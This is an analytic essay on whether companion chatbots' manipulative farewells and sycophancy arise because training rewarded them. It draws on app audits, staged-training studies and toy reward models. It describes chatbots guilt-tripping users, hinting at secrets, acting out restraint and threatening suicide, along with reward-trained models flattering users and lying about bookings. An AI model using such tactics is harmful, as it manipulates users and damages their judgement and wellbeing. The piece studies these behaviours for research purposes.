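Companion chatbots could answer a goodbye with "I'll be lonely" for different reasons, and a user could not tell which reason applied. One chatbot may have picked up the line from novels in pretraining. Another may say it because users who heard it kept talking, and training rewarded that. An employee may have written the line into a chatbot's instructions, or it may be a side effect of training on something unrelated, as in emergent misalignment.

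On a historical account, the line has a manipulative function only in the chatbot trained on users' reactions, and only if it kept users talking by clouding their judgement. The employee's line gains a function by selection only once the company keeps it because it works. But if she chose the line because she expected guilt to stop people leaving, it meets the condition in *Manipulative Machines* from the start.

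On a deployment account, these histories make no difference as long as the companies want the same thing from their chatbots. If manipulation requires an intention, the employee is the most likely to count as a manipulator, followed by a developer who rewarded long conversations without caring how the chatbot prolonged them.

These histories can also combine. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay by LawZero, which is developing an alternative to today's language models, describes pretraining as planting the seeds of goal-directed behaviour and reward training as growing them. In the toy version of the goodbye, for instance, the first pleas may have come from a novelist, while the rewards explain most of the later ones.

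A guilt trip in a novel works on another character, and it stays in print because readers enjoy the scene. Some human text, such as certain sales emails, is a harder case, because people kept it after seeing that it worked on readers. Even then, that success only indirectly explains why a model trained on the text uses the same tactic.

The connection is closer when one model learns from another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) notes that leading companies' models wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used to train three open models. Those companies had already trained their own models on people's preferences. Suppose raters' approval gave an older model a habit of flattery, and a newer model learned to imitate it. The newer model's habit is a copy by Millikan's test, because it would have flattered less if the older model had. If the older model's flattery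 won approval by impairing raters' judgement, the newer model's flattery is arguably manipulative by function too, even though its developers never rewarded it.

### What the companion apps reveal

The audit and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are good evidence that companion apps use manipulative goodbyes and that these keep people talking, but not that the goodbyes are there because they have this effect.

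Training could have selected for a particular reply to a goodbye only if some users said goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer ones were more likely to contain one. The influence also doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

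The mix of tactics is less consistent with selection. The table compares how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative replies in the audit with how long people stayed after an example of it in the experiment. People stayed for 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
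| Implying the companion will suffer | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something untold | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Acting out physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds |

If training on engagement had shaped this mix, the tactics that hold people longest should be among the most common, but the two most common had the weakest effects. This is only mild evidence against selection, because the experiment tested only one wording of each tactic, on people new to the companion, and because training can favour a line that was already common over one that works better.

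The comparison between apps is also inconclusive. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of manipulation at Flourish, the wellness app, as a sign that a company's aims affect how its companion behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and it may use a different model or different instructions. Advertising income also doesn't neatly predict the results. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie replied manipulatively to more than half of farewells, and Chai to far fewer.

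It is also unclear how often the tactics impaired anyone's judgement. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. They leave the question of how the behaviour arises to future research, but mention model optimisation, developers' prompts and fine-tuning as possible causes.

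Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, conclude more confidently that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. They interviewed 16 people who had dated companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. In the most alarming case, a companion threatened to kill himself when a woman tried to end the relationship. But another user had created him based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from the book or from that user's description of him. Selection could still have played a part if possessive characters rose in the platform's popularity rankings because people kept talking to them.

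### Selected for itself or carried along

The *behavioral selection model* is a way of predicting which habits an AI system will end up with. It uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A habit's influence is how much the system's choices would change if someone removed the habit, and training selects a habit to the extent that the habit's own actions increase its later influence. For the pleading chatbot, the graph might be:

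pleading → guilt → user stays → higher reward → more pleading.

A different graph fits the same observations:

sounding close → warmth → user stays → higher reward → sounding closer, with more pleading as a side effect.

Pleading and reward rise together in both graphs, but training selects *for* pleading only in the first. In the second, pleading becomes common because it shares a cause with the warmth that holds users' attention.

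The model treats what pretraining made likely as a separate influence, like a prior belief that a statistician updates on evidence. This influence explains pleas that a chatbot learned from novels and that never affected its reward. The model works less well when early accidents matter. If training penalises a chatbot for a few clumsy pleas, it may never try a subtler one that would have earned more reward.

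Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the problem in mathematical form. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. When training pushes only weakly towards reward, the change in how often a model shows such a trait is approximately

β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

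where *p* is the trait's rate before training and β is the strength of the push. For the toy version of the goodbye, this is β times the slope of 0.018 that drives the training. The answer is the same for both graphs, because the formula uses only the difference in average reward and not the reason for it.

Shapira and colleagues also measured this difference. They took questions in which the user suggests something false, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Agreement therefore changed in the direction the reward favored, but this does not show which feature of the agreeing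 replies raised their scores.

### Crossing the words with the layout

The subscription service can find out which feature of its page matters by testing the words and the layout in every combination. In the earlier case, the marketer changed both at once, and the new page kept 11% of departing customers while the old one kept 8%. The service now also builds a page with the old layout and the guilt-inducing words, and one with the new layout and the plain words, then sends 10,000 customers to each of the four pages. The table gives two possible sets of results, both invented.

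| | Old layout, plain words | Old layout, guilt | New layout, plain words | New layout, guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt helps | 8.0% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Guilt hurts | 8.0% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.0% |

In the top row, the guilt-inducing words add 2.2 percentage points on the old layout and 2.0 on the new one, an average of 2.1. The new layout adds an average of 0.9. In the bottom row, the words subtract an average of 0.9 points and the new layout adds an average of 3.9. In each row, the two averages add up to the three points the original test measured.

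The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of the words extends about 0.6 points either way, so either result would be clear. It would be harder to tell whether guilt works better on one layout than on the other, because the interval for that comparison is twice as wide. Narrowing it to the same width would take four times as many customers.

Even the result in the top row would not show that the words cloud people's judgement, since the words also tell customers something true about the staff. The service could try a fifth page that gives the same information without the reproach, such as "Your subscription helps to pay eleven reporters", and see how much of the gain remains. A week later, it could also email all the customers who stayed and offer them a one-click way to cancel. If the guilt-inducing page then lost its lead, this would suggest that many of the people it had held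 back did not want to stay once they had thought about it. The comparison should include everyone the software sent to each page, because the people who stay after a guilt trip may differ from those who stay after a plain message.

### Testing a trained model

A natural way to start with a chatbot is to count its pleas before and after training on rewards. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sycophancy. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's opinions, and flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

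Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On personal advice, for example, Tülu 3's sycophancy score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% when the model learned to imitate example answers, then fell to 73.7% afterward, when it went through preference training.

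Even if a tactic becomes more common after training on rewards, it may not be there because it manipulates. OLMo 3's largest late increase was an 11.7-point rise in how often it sided with users' opinions. It came in a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as using verifiable rewards. Such rewards typically depend on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it pleases anyone, so the increase may have been a by-product.

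A broad label can also cover tactics with different histories. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model with only pretraining already gave weight to a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to a professor. But the three of these models that could be tested on pushback mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Later versions gave in more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give in was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training weakened it. An experiment on goodbyes should therefore count guilt trips and hints of secrets separately.

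A tactic can also become less common for unrelated reasons. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much more confident in their own answers, so a user's suggestion changed fewer answers, even though it often shifted the models' probabilities as much as before. Similarly, a chatbot might plead less only because it has learned to write shorter replies.

Other work suggests that training often amplifies tendencies a model already has. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), later training strengthens the existing parts of a model that carry a user's stated opinion rather than creating a new mechanism. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 741 versions of models from 30 families to see how far earlier versions predict a released model's response to pressure. In experiments by Williams and colleagues with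 simulated users, training a chatbot on users' approval increased both a behavior that had been rare, lying about bookings, and one it already showed readily, agreeing with users' politics.

A more direct test is to train the same starting model twice, once with the usual rewards and once with rewards that ignore whether the user stayed. If pleas to stay become common only in the first version, the reward for keeping users explains them. Penalising pleas would not test this, because it would also suppress pleas the model learned from novels.

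Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that avoids this problem in theory. It lowers the reward for replies with the trait just enough that training does not make the trait more common. In the toy version this reduction is 0.2, the guilt-inducing reply's whole advantage. They have not tried the correction on a real model, and the correction would not distinguish the two graphs. If guilt trips usually come with warmth, it would cancel the advantage of the warmth too. To separate the two effects, developers would need to compare replies that are equally warm and differ only in the guilt trip, much as the service separates its words from its layout.

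Developers can also see what happens when a tactic stops working. Suppose the simulated users stop responding to guilt, so that 40% of them stay whichever goodbye they get. In the toy version, a chatbot that had learned to plead nine times in ten would go on doing so, because the two replies now earn the same reward and nothing pushes the probability in either direction.

The result is different if training also penalises departures from the original model, as Shapira and colleagues assume. The best policy then satisfies

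new odds = original odds × e^(β × difference in reward),

where the odds are those of the guilt-inducing reply against the plain one. With a reward difference of 0.2 and a β of 22, the guilt-inducing reply goes from 10% to about 90%. When the difference disappears, the best policy returns to 10%. Pleas that fade in this way are good evidence that their success had been sustaining them, but pleas that persist could have either history.

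Asking the chatbot why it pleads doesn't help much. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason, the models tended to justify whatever training had rewarded.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* offers a rival way to classify these cases, using four features that definitions of manipulation often include. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if it reasons about or plans how its behaviour serves an objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is often defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

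Incentive comes closest to function, but a chatbot trained on engagement has an incentive to plead even if it never learns to plead, or learned all its pleas from novels. The pleas have a function only if the incentive helped produce them. Incentives are easier to check in one respect, because a developer can look for them before training begins.

The paper suggests testing for intent by checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence. If a chatbot switches from guilt to hinting at a secret when guilt isn't working on someone, it may be planning. If its behaviour changes only with retraining, selection is the better explanation. The test is imperfect because training could have rewarded switching tactics.

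The paper treats covertness as probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. By this standard, an open plea is a doubtful case, and the hint of something untold is a better candidate. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, people rated all five kinds of manipulative farewell as more manipulative than a neutral one. But the hint did not significantly increase their intention to quit the app or complain about it, or their belief that the company should be liable.

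Harm is difficult to measure because people change even without the app's influence. If a companion app kept a user up until two in the morning, that user might otherwise have slept, or might have lain awake feeling lonely. Deciding which changes are harmful also requires a value judgement. Yet users may have more reason to care about harm than about function, since a plea does the same damage whatever its origin.

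### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can count an app's pleas and measure their effect on volunteers, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Outsiders could also repeat the audit after every update, or set up some accounts that always give in to pleas and others that never do. If the app began to treat these accounts differently, it would be adapting to what works. The original audit could not have detected this, because the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations so that the apps wouldn't remember earlier conversations.

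Outsiders usually can't see the app's instructions, the replies that training rewarded or the A/B tests in which a pleading version won. *Characterizing Manipulation* observes that outside researchers rarely get permission to study a recommendation system, since the findings might damage its owner's reputation. Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm but withheld the trained models' parameters, which an audit for manipulation would have needed most. LawZero similarly notes that studies have tended to find goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed without establishing where it came from.

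Open models are easier to investigate, but releasing the final parameters is not enough. Yang and colleagues could compare stages of training only because the developers had published intermediate versions and most of the training data, which few developers do. Even then, they could not trace how preference training had shaped the company models that wrote some of the examples.

A court can order a company to hand over its records, as the case against Amazon showed, but the records may not reveal whether a tactic is there because it manipulates. A test log might record that the new page won but not why. If a company never trained its chatbot without the reward for keeping users, its engineers may not know why the chatbot pleads with users to stay.
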